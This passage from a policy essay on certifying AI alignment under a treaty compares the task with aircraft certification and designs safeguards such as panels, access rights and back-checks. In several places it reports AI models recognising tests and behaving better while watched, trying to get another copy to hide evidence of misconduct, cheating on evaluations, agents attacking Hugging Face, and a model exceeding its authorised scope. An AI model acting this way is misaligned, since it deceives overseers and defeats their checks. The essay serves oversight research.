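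A rough calculation with invented figures shows why this matters to a certifier. Suppose that a model does something seriously wrong in 1 per cent of real situations. If it behaved the same way in 1,000 realistic tests, its chance of a clean record would be about one in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If it instead recognised 90 per cent of the tests and behaved well in all of those, it would misbehave in only 0.1 per cent of the tests, and its chance of a clean record would rise to 37 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

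Volkswagen exploited a similar weakness when it programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly while it lasted. Engineers had written that software, so investigators could find it and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. An AI model can learn during training to behave better when it detects a test, without anyone intending it, so a developer could honestly submit a system that misleads the certifier.

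Good results are also ambiguous when models can recognise tests. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct, which included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR wrote that it might worry more if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection. A certifier could not distinguish a safer model from an evasive one with a conventional pre-release test unless it had deep access to the developer's internal systems. An applicant would naturally say that its model had become safer, and the certifier might have no evidence to dispute it.

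Evaluators could keep test questions secret so that developers cannot train for them. When Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which evaluators did this, the gap between test scores and users' satisfaction shrank on most tests but grew on a few. The simulation concerned ordinary usefulness, and the researchers treat it as a source of hypotheses, so it provides little direct evidence about alignment. Secrecy also would not stop a model from recognising that a situation is artificial, even if it had never seen that situation before.

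### Who tests frontier models now?

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do some of the testing with public money. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes ongoing testing of the company's systems and the value of the governments' expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence and threat modelling. The institutes need developers' cooperation, though not their fees. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a process, also voluntary, for the US government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

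Private evaluators depend on developers even more. For METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it access to the finished model, a version without some of its restrictions, and the raw text of the model's reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. The pressure on METR therefore comes less from fees than from its need for access, since a developer that dislikes a report can refuse access next time.

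Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for judging such arrangements, and place the best current practice in AI at the first. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second soon, which would require auditors to see more non-public information and rely less on what the company says. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A treaty would presumably require the fourth for a potentially catastrophic system, because the applicant's home state might help to hide a problem.

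Developers have recently offered more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both its training methods and its finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, as Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reported.

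Negotiations over the details were harder. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That might protect secrets, but it would leave the evaluator with a single important client.

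On 15 October Anthropic announced terms that were considerably better for METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it.

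These terms apply only to the most trusted evaluators. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and organisations in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews part of Anthropic's latest risk report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it more freedom. This may be a sensible way to build trust, but it lets the company being evaluated decide how much freedom its evaluator has.

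Boeing's authorized representatives were company employees who did work for the regulator, whereas METR's embedded evaluators work inside Anthropic for an outside organisation. METR's staff should find it easier to report bad news, because Anthropic does not control their careers. But they share an office with the people they are judging, and could gradually come to see risks as those people do. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Clubic, Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank supervisors are backed by a government, while METR's staff can publish a warning but cannot stop a release.

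OpenAI's handling of an earlier investigation suggests why the right to publish matters. In July 2026, a group of its AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the incident and removed non-public data. The researchers involved said the main conclusions remained. More than 200 scientists and researchers have since signed an open letter calling for independent evaluations, wide access to models and protection for evaluators from retaliation.

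### A national interest in the answer

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises four layers of control:

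1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop the standards themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Boeing's certification unit at least worked to FAA rules, and the FAA issued the type certificate. Under the accord, a company could choose its evaluator, receive a damning report and release its model anyway without breaking any law. But the accord does make outside evaluation normal across the industry, so a developer should find it harder to refuse.

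When the White House presented the accord, the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A few days later Trump created a task force to coordinate federal policy, keep America ahead of the world in AI, and report on AI's risks. Officials responsible for both protecting America's lead and reporting on risks would find it awkward to support a foreign body that refused a certificate to an American model.

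Boeing was a national champion too, and Congress moved a safety deadline partly because jobs and orders were at stake. A frontier AI developer can also argue that a late certificate would change the balance of power, which is a stronger argument and one that airliner manufacturers can rarely make. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build advanced AI first. If he is right, an American government might reasonably regard a refusal to certify as a threat to national security, and a Chinese government could make the same case for its own developers.

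Each certification decision matters more when there are few developers. A regulator that certifies thousands of products can refuse one without a political crisis, but a treaty body might deal with only a handful of companies. Stein and colleagues think that public bodies may need to do more of the auditing themselves while developers are few and the risks are uncertain. Public auditing would reduce commercial pressure on the auditors but would not protect them from their own government, which might want the model more than the developer's shareholders do.

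### What happens after approval?

Airliners change slowly enough for regulators to review each major version, though the MAX showed that they can rely too much on an old certificate. AI developers replace their models within months. In late 2025 METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly by comparing it with GPT-5. After evaluating GPT-5, METR had found that further incremental development was unlikely to create certain serious risks. It judged the new model to be incremental, as it saw no important changes in the model's design, its training incentives or what it could do in the world.

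This is close to the reasoning behind a derivative aircraft certificate, and it has the same weakness, which is that many small changes can add up to a large one. If each of 12 updates raised a danger by 10 per cent, the last model would be more than three times as dangerous as the first. The 737 took half a century to reach its 12th derivative, but AI models can change faster. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. About seven months later, its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, roughly four times as long, though METR had revised its set of tasks in between.

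A system can also change without a new model. Developers adjust the surrounding software, customers connect the system to new tools, and people find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that they lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Davis and colleagues cite research in which more than 57 per cent of the measures used for responsible AI examined the model and only 3 per cent examined the full system. Certifying only the model could miss dangers that arise from how the parts of a system work together, as those of MCAS did.

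Frequent updates would give an applicant many chances to press for a lighter review. Reviewing every update in full would also be very expensive, and a treaty body that insisted on it might be unable to keep up. The FAA increased delegation on the MAX while its own office was short of staff, and an AI certifier would be tempted to do the same several times a year.

### Safety promises under competition

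Some erosion has already happened without a treaty. In 2024 Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, confirmed a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

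The new condition depends on competitors' progress, which has no bearing on whether Anthropic's own safeguards work. By that standard, the change looks more like erosion than a response to better evidence. There is still a serious argument for it, because if one careful developer stops and the others do not, the world may get the same dangerous systems from less careful companies. Anthropic at least made the change openly, and few other companies had made such a promise in the first place.

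Earlier, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, its Preparedness Framework, had allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had actually changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them. The American Bureau of Shipping likewise did not act on its own to impose its stricter rule for old tankers. A treaty that bound every leading developer would remove much of the excuse for relaxing safeguards, at least until a serious competitor appeared outside it.

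Developers also paused training or withheld a model several times in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

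These decisions are evidence that companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a new model would have helped them do it. Boeing, by contrast, kept delivering aircraft with an alert that it knew did not work. But most of the pauses followed embarrassing incidents, and the companies chose when to stop and when to resume. The pauses show that a developer can hold back its own product, which is easier than accepting someone else's decision to block it.

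### Learning from failure

After the MAX crashes, regulators could still ground the aircraft and Congress could rewrite the law. The crashes were a terrible way to discover that the aircraft had been wrongly certified, but the harm was limited and the institutions that had made the mistake survived to correct it. If a powerful misaligned AI system were wrongly certified, it might prevent people from shutting it down or do damage they could not recover from, and they might never get the chance to correct the mistake. Nobody knows how likely this is.

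A certifier would have the weakest incentive to be strict when a false pass could lead to catastrophe, because there might be no court left to punish it. The owners of a private certifier could lose everything, but so could everyone else, so that risk would not make them stricter than their competitors.

Smaller failures could provide the missing feedback. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, yet it led to pauses and helped persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down. He fears that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thinks developers can learn an enormous amount from current models about what goes wrong. If stronger models fail in the same ways as weaker ones, developers can correct many problems before they become catastrophic.

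Engineers can learn about metal fatigue in a large aircraft by studying a smaller one, because the physics is the same. A more capable AI model, however, might learn to hide behaviour that a weaker one displayed openly, which is why METR would not take a sudden improvement at face value. A long period without incidents could then make politicians more willing to relax the tests just as the tests became less informative.

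### Where AI is easier to certify

In some respects, software would be easier to certify than aircraft. Every finished aircraft needs its own inspection because a worker can leave out four bolts. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a finding about one applies to all of them if they run with the same software and tools. But the copies also share every flaw, and thousands of them can act on it at once.

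Several parties can also test a model at the same time without waiting for a prototype. Anthropic, the UK institute and Apollo Research all examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 and noticed that it recognised tests. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published evaluations of each other's models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic thought two OpenAI models were at least as well aligned as its own, but found worrying behaviour in two others, especially when users tried to misuse them. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well against attempts to bypass their built-in safeguards.

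Such exchanges resemble the back-checks that exposed false pollution reports in Gujarat. A competitor has little commercial reason to excuse a rival's faults, though two companies that test each other regularly might become lenient. The results of the exercise were soon out of date because both companies released newer models after the tests. Independent repeat tests are most useful if the testers use different methods, since a model that recognises one artificial situation as a test may recognise similar ones.

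Researchers can also look inside a model. Anthropic's attempt to weaken Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests was crude, but no inspector could intervene in a dishonest garage owner's thinking in a similar way. If these methods improve, a certifier might be able to compare how a model behaves when it suspects it is being tested and when it doesn't.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it everywhere within hours, faster than Boeing could have recalled its aircraft. Davis and colleagues describe how an Argentine financial start-up suddenly lost access to Anthropic's Claude, which disrupted more than 60 of its accounts. Such disruption also shows why withdrawal would meet resistance, since a hospital or bank that relied on a model would want it back. Fast withdrawal no longer helps if the developer has published the model's weights, if someone has stolen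 them, or if the system does its damage inside the company before release.

### Which differences matter most?

Nobody has yet issued or refused an alignment certificate, so any ranking of these differences is an inference from other industries and from current AI testing. One way to rank them is by whether money and law could solve the problem. A government could pay evaluators, give them a legal right of access, and require a new review after every major update. Funding, access and repeat review are serious weaknesses today, but aviation had versions of these problems too, and the 2020 Act shows that legislators can at least reduce them.

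The lack of a reliable test is harder to solve. Even under a generous law, a certifier could not tell whether a model was safe or had recognised that it was being tested. As long as experts can defend both a pass and a refusal, a powerful applicant can get a pass by supporting the experts who favour one. The lack of a reliable test is probably the most important difference from an aircraft certificate, because it makes a false pass hard to prove even when everyone has the same evidence.

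The next most important problem is that a failure may leave no second chance. This matters much more for the systems a treaty would be meant to control than for today's models, whose failures people have so far been able to investigate. National rivalry would make the first two problems worse, because a government that badly wants a model can most easily press for its approval when the evidence is unclear and the harm has not happened.

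Most of the advantages of software depend on access that developers can currently grant or withhold. With guaranteed access, a treaty body could run more tests than any aviation authority, and at lower cost. An alignment certificate would then be less exposed to pressure than it is now, but probably still more exposed than an aircraft certificate until researchers had a test that reliably predicted how models behave after release.

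## How could a treaty body be built to refuse an unsafe system?

Until researchers have a reliable test of alignment, a treaty body will often have to decide on disputed evidence, and its decisions will depend heavily on who has the burden of proof. An unresolved dispute ends in refusal if the applicant must show that its system is safe, but in release if the certifier must show that the system is dangerous. Under the second rule, a powerful applicant only needs to keep its experts arguing to get its system released.

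### What recent proposals do without a certificate

Among recent proposals, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the strictest rule for refusing an unsafe system, and the agreement that Finke recommends has a much weaker one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that it left open how the limits would be enforced. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) describes an open letter from about 400 scientists in 34 countries. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil.

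| Proposal | Who could refuse | What follows without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | An American or a Chinese inspector at the data centre | A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations cannot start |
| Finke | The members, who must agree on conditions for safe development | The computing limits stay, but expire after five years unless members agree to extend them |
| OpenAI | Unspecified | Developers should not cross a capability threshold until they have shown that their safeguards are sufficient |
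| The scientists' letter | An international body would set the standards for containment | Advanced models would at first stay disconnected from outside networks |
| LaForge and Orr's plan | The participating governments | The developer loses access to their combined markets |

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a member that discovers a training run above the limits must stop it, and can restart it only with the approval of the treaty's technical body. Members would presume that a developer who broke the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so claiming a harmless purpose would not be a defense. Members could respond with sanctions and, in the end, disrupt the project.

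During the first five years, Finke's new organisation would propose the conditions for safe development. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the limits by two years or end the agreement. The extension would also need their agreement, so a state that wanted the limits gone could reject both the conditions and the extension, then wait. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of members might be enough, but this would help only if no single state in the group could block the rest.

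A safer default would keep the limits in force until the members agreed to lift them, even if the treaty body was deadlocked or had run out of money. Otherwise, a state could free its developers from the limits by paralysing the certifier. However, a deadlock might then keep a safe and useful system from the public for years. A strict default also comes under pressure as it takes effect, as happened when Congress changed the deadline for the 737's cockpit alerts.

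### Writing the standard

Developers will press for measures on which their own systems do well, and governments will press for wording loose enough to suit their industries. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Citing TechCrunch, InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The company would also use other tests and may have suggested this one in good faith, but a treaty body that adopted it in its present form would be letting applicants assess their own systems.

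The treaty body could finish the standard before anyone applies under it. It should also decide in advance how testers will count disputed results, such as the attempts to cheat that moved METR's estimate for one model from 11 hours to more than 270. If the body later made the test easier, the change would apply only to applications filed at least a year afterwards. Stricter rules may have to take effect sooner. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed technical body make urgent changes to limits immediately, but the governing council would have to approve any change for it to last beyond 30 days.

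The evidence for settling standards early comes from past failures, not experiments. One such failure was the alerting rule, which Congress changed when it was obvious who would benefit. But an early deadline does not stop states from weakening the standard during the original negotiations, as happened with the nuclear safety amendment in Vienna.

Voting rules may help prevent powerful states from weakening the standard. Trager and colleagues note that consensus tends in practice to favour such states. They point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood and gives environmental, social and economic groups equal voting power in its highest body. An AI treaty could similarly require the consent of most of the states that have no leading developer before anyone relaxed the standard. However, a rigid standard might exclude a safe design that nobody had foreseen, or fail to cover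 a danger that appeared after the negotiations ended.

### Gaining access

A developer can delay a review by withholding a model or its records, and its government can forbid it to share them. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic then stopped British officials from examining Claude Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the White House reversed its policy in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister. That account and Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) both rely on *The Telegraph*.

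The American government understandably wanted to be sure that models were secure before they went abroad. But the episode shows how easily the strongest state can stop an examination by a close ally that has no legal right to it. A treaty body would need that right, and its review period should not begin until it has full access. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, failing to give the technical body enough access to training data is itself a ground for refusing the run, so a developer would gain nothing by withholding a damaging file.

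Developers would reasonably worry about theft. The draft lets staff examine the data only under supervision, requires a log of who has seen what, and bars inspectors from taking storage devices out of the building. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest using AI tools to summarise material too sensitive to share. That would be risky if the developer's own model wrote the summary, because the certifier would be trusting the system it was supposed to test.

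Arms control provides decent evidence that states will admit foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. But those inspectors had much less to copy than someone examining a frontier model would, and a stolen model could put a dangerous system in the hands of a less careful developer.

### Choosing, paying and checking the testers

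Developers will want friendly testers, and governments will want their own institutes to do the work. Assigning testers by lot and paying them from a central fund removes much of their reason to please the applicant. The Gujarat experiment makes this one of the better-supported safeguards, but the researchers tested it together with other reforms, and on pollution, which is far easier to measure than alignment.

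Only a few organisations can examine a frontier model, so choosing among them by lottery would achieve little. The treaty body could instead draw individual experts from a larger pool of universities, institutes and private evaluators, excluding anyone with recent financial ties to the applicant. It would have to pay well because it would compete with the developers for the same people. Teams drawn from different institutions would also need time to learn to work together.

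The fund's money should come from dues fixed by a formula. Voluntary gifts let the donor ask for something in return, as the World Bank's managers feared when they needed China's support for a capital increase. Scher and colleagues propose collecting assessed contributions, but only from members of the governing council, which would begin with just the United States and China. If the two paid equal shares, either could halve the budget by stopping its payments. A reserve covering two years' work would reduce that threat, though governments may dislike leaving so much money idle. The treaty body could also refuse to consider applications from a country that was badly in arrears.

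Random back-checks deter repeated cheating better than they deter a single false result. If the treaty body repeats a random 20 per cent of tests, as in Gujarat, a tester who falsifies ten results has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). For a single false result, the chance is only 20 per cent. The treaty body should therefore always repeat the tests on which its verdict depends and choose its other back-checks at random.

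The second team should also use different methods. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues, who paid testers to try to get harmful answers from an AI system in ten test cases. After a combined 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded in all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty body that only repeated the first trial might have become more confident in a false result. But a public challenge is unsuitable for a system that could do serious damage during the test, so the second team would often have to be closed.

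### Protecting the staff and their findings

The officials who decide will face threats to their jobs and offers of better ones. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the council appoints the director-general for four years, can renew the appointment once, and can recall the director-general at any time. The United States and China would both have to agree to a recall, so neither could remove the director-general alone. But a director-general who hoped for a second term would need to please both countries.

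A single seven-year term would remove the director's hope of reappointment. The treaty could limit dismissal to serious misconduct and require a tribunal to hear the case before the director leaves. José Bustani won his case, but over a year after he lost his job. The treaty could also count abstentions as votes against dismissal, which would have kept Bustani in office. These rules would make it harder to remove a director who was merely bad at the job. Their benefits may also be limited, since Lall found that independence on paper did not clearly improve performance.

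Junior staff need protection too. Some at the World Bank risked losing their right of residence if they spoke up. The treaty body's host country could guarantee staff that right for a year or two after their contracts end. Waiting periods before staff may join a developer would also help, though they make recruitment harder.

Managers should not be able to change a finding unnoticed. Testers could sign their raw results the day they obtain them and send copies to archives in several countries. Anyone who suspected tampering could then compare the copies, as WADA did with the Moscow laboratory's data. The body could also publish the panels' reasons, including any dissent, so that an official who overruled them would have to explain why. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full audit reports to company boards and sometimes regulators, and publishing a redacted version. Some redaction is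 unavoidable because a detailed account of how a model failed could teach criminals to misuse it, but the applicant should not decide what to remove.

Employees also need a safe way to report what the official records leave out. Scher and colleagues would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, cancel contracts that silence them, and offer asylum and safe travel. The case for protecting insiders is strong because they exposed so much about Boeing and Russian doping. Asylum is harder to arrange between rivals, since an American engineer who fled to China with details of a secret project would look like a spy. Neutral countries could take such people in, but they would still need to investigate the reports, because a disgruntled employee or a competitor might send a false one.

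### How many panels should have to agree?

Suppose that a panel of experts wrongly passes an unsafe system 20 per cent of the time and wrongly refuses a safe one 10 per cent of the time. These figures are invented. If the treaty body requires three panels to agree before it certifies a system, and their errors are independent, the chance of passing an unsafe system falls to 0.8 per cent (0.2³), but the chance of refusing a safe one rises to 27.1 per cent (1 − 0.9³). If only two of the three panels must agree, the body will refuse fewer safe systems but pass many more unsafe ones.

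A panel may also be dishonest. The table shows what happens if an applicant has captured one panel and it passes everything, or if a rival controls one panel and it refuses everything.

| Rule | False pass, honest panels | False pass, one captured panel | False refusal, honest panels | False refusal, one hostile panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel decides | 20% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Two of three must agree | 10.4% | 36% | 2.8% | 19% |
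| All three must agree | 0.8% | 4% | 27.1% | 100% |

Requiring every panel to approve a system is the best protection against an applicant that can bribe or frighten one panel, but it also lets a hostile state block any approval. The value of unanimity depends on how much worse it is to pass an unsafe system than to refuse a safe one. If one application in ten is unsafe and all the panels are honest, unanimity does less expected harm than a two-thirds vote when a false pass is at least about 23 times as harmful as a false refusal. If only one in 100 is unsafe, the threshold rises to about 250 times. The harm ratio for a system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe would easily exceed either threshold, but the ratio for an ordinary business tool might not.

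This calculation assumes that the panels' errors are independent. If all three panels read the same file from the developer and it omits a dangerous test, they may all make the same mistake, and the rate of false passes can stay at 20 per cent. If the panels succeed or fail together in only a quarter of cases, the rate is 5.6 per cent, seven times the rate with fully independent errors. Each panel should therefore have its own access to the model, design its own tests and submit its findings before seeing the others'. That could triple the cost of a review, and it would not help against a model that could recognise all three sets of tests.

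A developer whose safe system was refused would deserve another chance. One complete retest by three new panels would reduce false refusals to 7.3 per cent but raise false passes to about 1.6 per cent. Allowing many retests would be dangerous because an unsafe system that could try ten times would have a 7.7 per cent chance of passing at least once, even if all three panels had to approve it. The treaty body could allow one retest without changes and require evidence that the system had really been corrected before any further attempt.

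### Inspectors from rival states

A treaty body could form panels that an applicant cannot easily influence by choosing inspectors from countries that fear the applicant's success. An American inspector has little reason to overlook a danger in a Chinese model, and vice versa. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on this idea. In their proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run, and each government could also check compliance with its own intelligence services.

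An inspector could refuse a safe system to hold back a rival. Article IV of the draft lets either inspector withhold approval without giving reasons or meeting a deadline, though another article provides for settling disputes. A better rule would require the inspector to identify a failed test or missing evidence within, say, 60 days. A panel from neutral countries could then repeat the test. If the inspector missed the deadline, the panel would decide. The system should not pass automatically, because the applicant could then win approval by slowing the inspection down.

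Rivals might also trade favours. If China's inspectors passed a doubtful American run this month, America's inspectors could pass a doubtful Chinese one next month, and both governments would be pleased. Arms control offers less guidance on this, because its inspectors mostly counted weapons and did not license them. Back-checks by neutral states would make such a trade harder to hide.

A treaty body meant to refuse powerful applicants should also let a state veto an approval, but never a refusal, a pause or an inspection of its own territory. The draft lets each member of the governing council veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, this would let the United States cancel an order to pause an American training run that had shown worrying behaviour. The draft also requires the council's consensus before inspectors can make a surprise visit to a suspected site, so China could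 block a visit to a site in China.

Inspectors from rival states would also have good reason to look for secrets. Trager and colleagues write that states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to obtain nuclear know-how. Scher and colleagues would limit what inspectors can take away, but they would also have the technical body pass everything relevant to compliance, unfiltered, to both Washington and Beijing. Since the body can ask for copies of the models, each government might obtain the other's technology this way. The danger is smaller in their proposal than it would be elsewhere, because the runs they would allow are below the current frontier. Under a treaty that certified the most advanced systems, inspectors could work on the developer's premises, using computers that never leave the building, and report only the results needed for the verdict.

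### Recognition by other states

A refusal has little effect if other countries still buy the system, and a powerful state may press them to buy it. Developers can also offer them investment or early access in return for recognition. The trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose are the main countermeasure, especially if they apply automatically. A treaty could also let any member reject a system that the treaty body had passed, so that a mistaken approval would not bind every member. Britain used a similar freedom in 2015, when it stopped flights to and from Egypt's Sharm el-Sheikh airport after a Russia-bound airliner crashed in the Sinai.

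Few countries could examine a frontier model alone. According to PYMNTS, LaForge and Orr suggest that middle powers share testing facilities and require tests and independent audits before a system can enter their combined markets. This would give smaller states a power closer to port inspection than they have now. But a developer that used its system only in its own data centre would not need access to those markets. Governments would also be tempted to refuse foreign systems to protect their own companies, so they should have to publish their reasons and apply the same tests to domestic systems.

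### Approving updates and withdrawing certificates

Developers will describe most updates as minor, and a government proud of its industry will probably support them. A certificate could expire after a year, or sooner if the system changes substantially. Scher and colleagues propose that the technical body approve a list of small permitted changes before training begins, which would at least stop the developer from deciding later what counts as small. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviews after major releases and serious incidents, with automatic monitoring of whatever changes daily.

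The treaty body should compare each update with the last version that it fully tested. Suppose it requires a full review whenever a measured danger has risen by 25 per cent. If each update raises the danger by 10 per cent and the body compares it only with the previous update, it will never require a review. If it compares each update with the last fully tested version, the third will trigger a review, because the danger will have risen by 33 per cent in total. The history of the 737 supports this kind of rule, but nobody has shown where the limit should be for AI.

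The workload could be heavy. If three panels examined every major update, five developers with six updates each per year would need 90 panel reviews annually. The treaty body would have to avoid delegating the work back to the applicants to clear the queue. It could limit how many applications each developer may file per year, but this would slow down useful updates as well as dangerous ones.

Withdrawing a certificate is harder than refusing one, because customers may already depend on the system. A treaty could let any one of three panels suspend a certificate for 30 days, but require all three to restore it. Developers could keep an earlier certified version ready for customers to return to. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX, which shows that an authority can withdraw a widely used product, but they acted only after two aircraft had crashed. A false alarm would be expensive, and a hostile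 panel could cause several, so the body should replace a panel if neutral retests repeatedly fail to support its suspensions.

A suspension cannot recall model weights once they are published, so the treaty body should decide on publication separately, using a stricter test. A system could also cause damage inside the company before release, which is a good reason to require approval before training, as Scher and colleagues do.

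### What if a powerful state leaves?

States have left important agreements before. In his survey of earlier treaties, Finke lists America's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many members of that treaty do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal. The United States also left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it and then gave notice that it would leave again. Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, before the treaty expired.

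A state whose leading developer had been refused could do the same. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. That is sensible for his purpose, but a refused developer might have to wait only four months. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires a year's notice. A longer period would give other members more time to react but could discourage states from joining or lead them to break the treaty instead of leaving it properly. Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

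Members could discourage withdrawal by cancelling a departing state's certificates and its access to chips and markets on the day it left. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended effects. But states may comply more readily where they already want to trade, so this finding does not prove that trade penalties would keep a great power in an AI treaty. A government that believed a system would give it military superiority might accept the loss of foreign sales. Trager and colleagues' proposal would not cover such a system, because it applies only to civilian AI.

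Finke notes that some researchers have imagined members jointly holding keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that one could halt a violation by withholding its key. Members could then physically enforce a refusal, but each would also have a way to damage the others' economies, and the technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips secure enough against covert tampering by states would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available sooner. In the meantime, they would gather AI chips in declared facilities, where inspectors could find them and governments could disable them if necessary.

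None of this would force the United States or China to obey. But if the body published its refusal with reasons, other governments would know which system to keep out and what to prepare for, and opponents in either country would have something specific to cite. President Trump has already called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard, so a treaty that needed his government's consent could not begin soon. The middle powers could start without that consent, but they would have much less information about the systems they were judging.

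### What if leading firms use certificates to keep out rivals?

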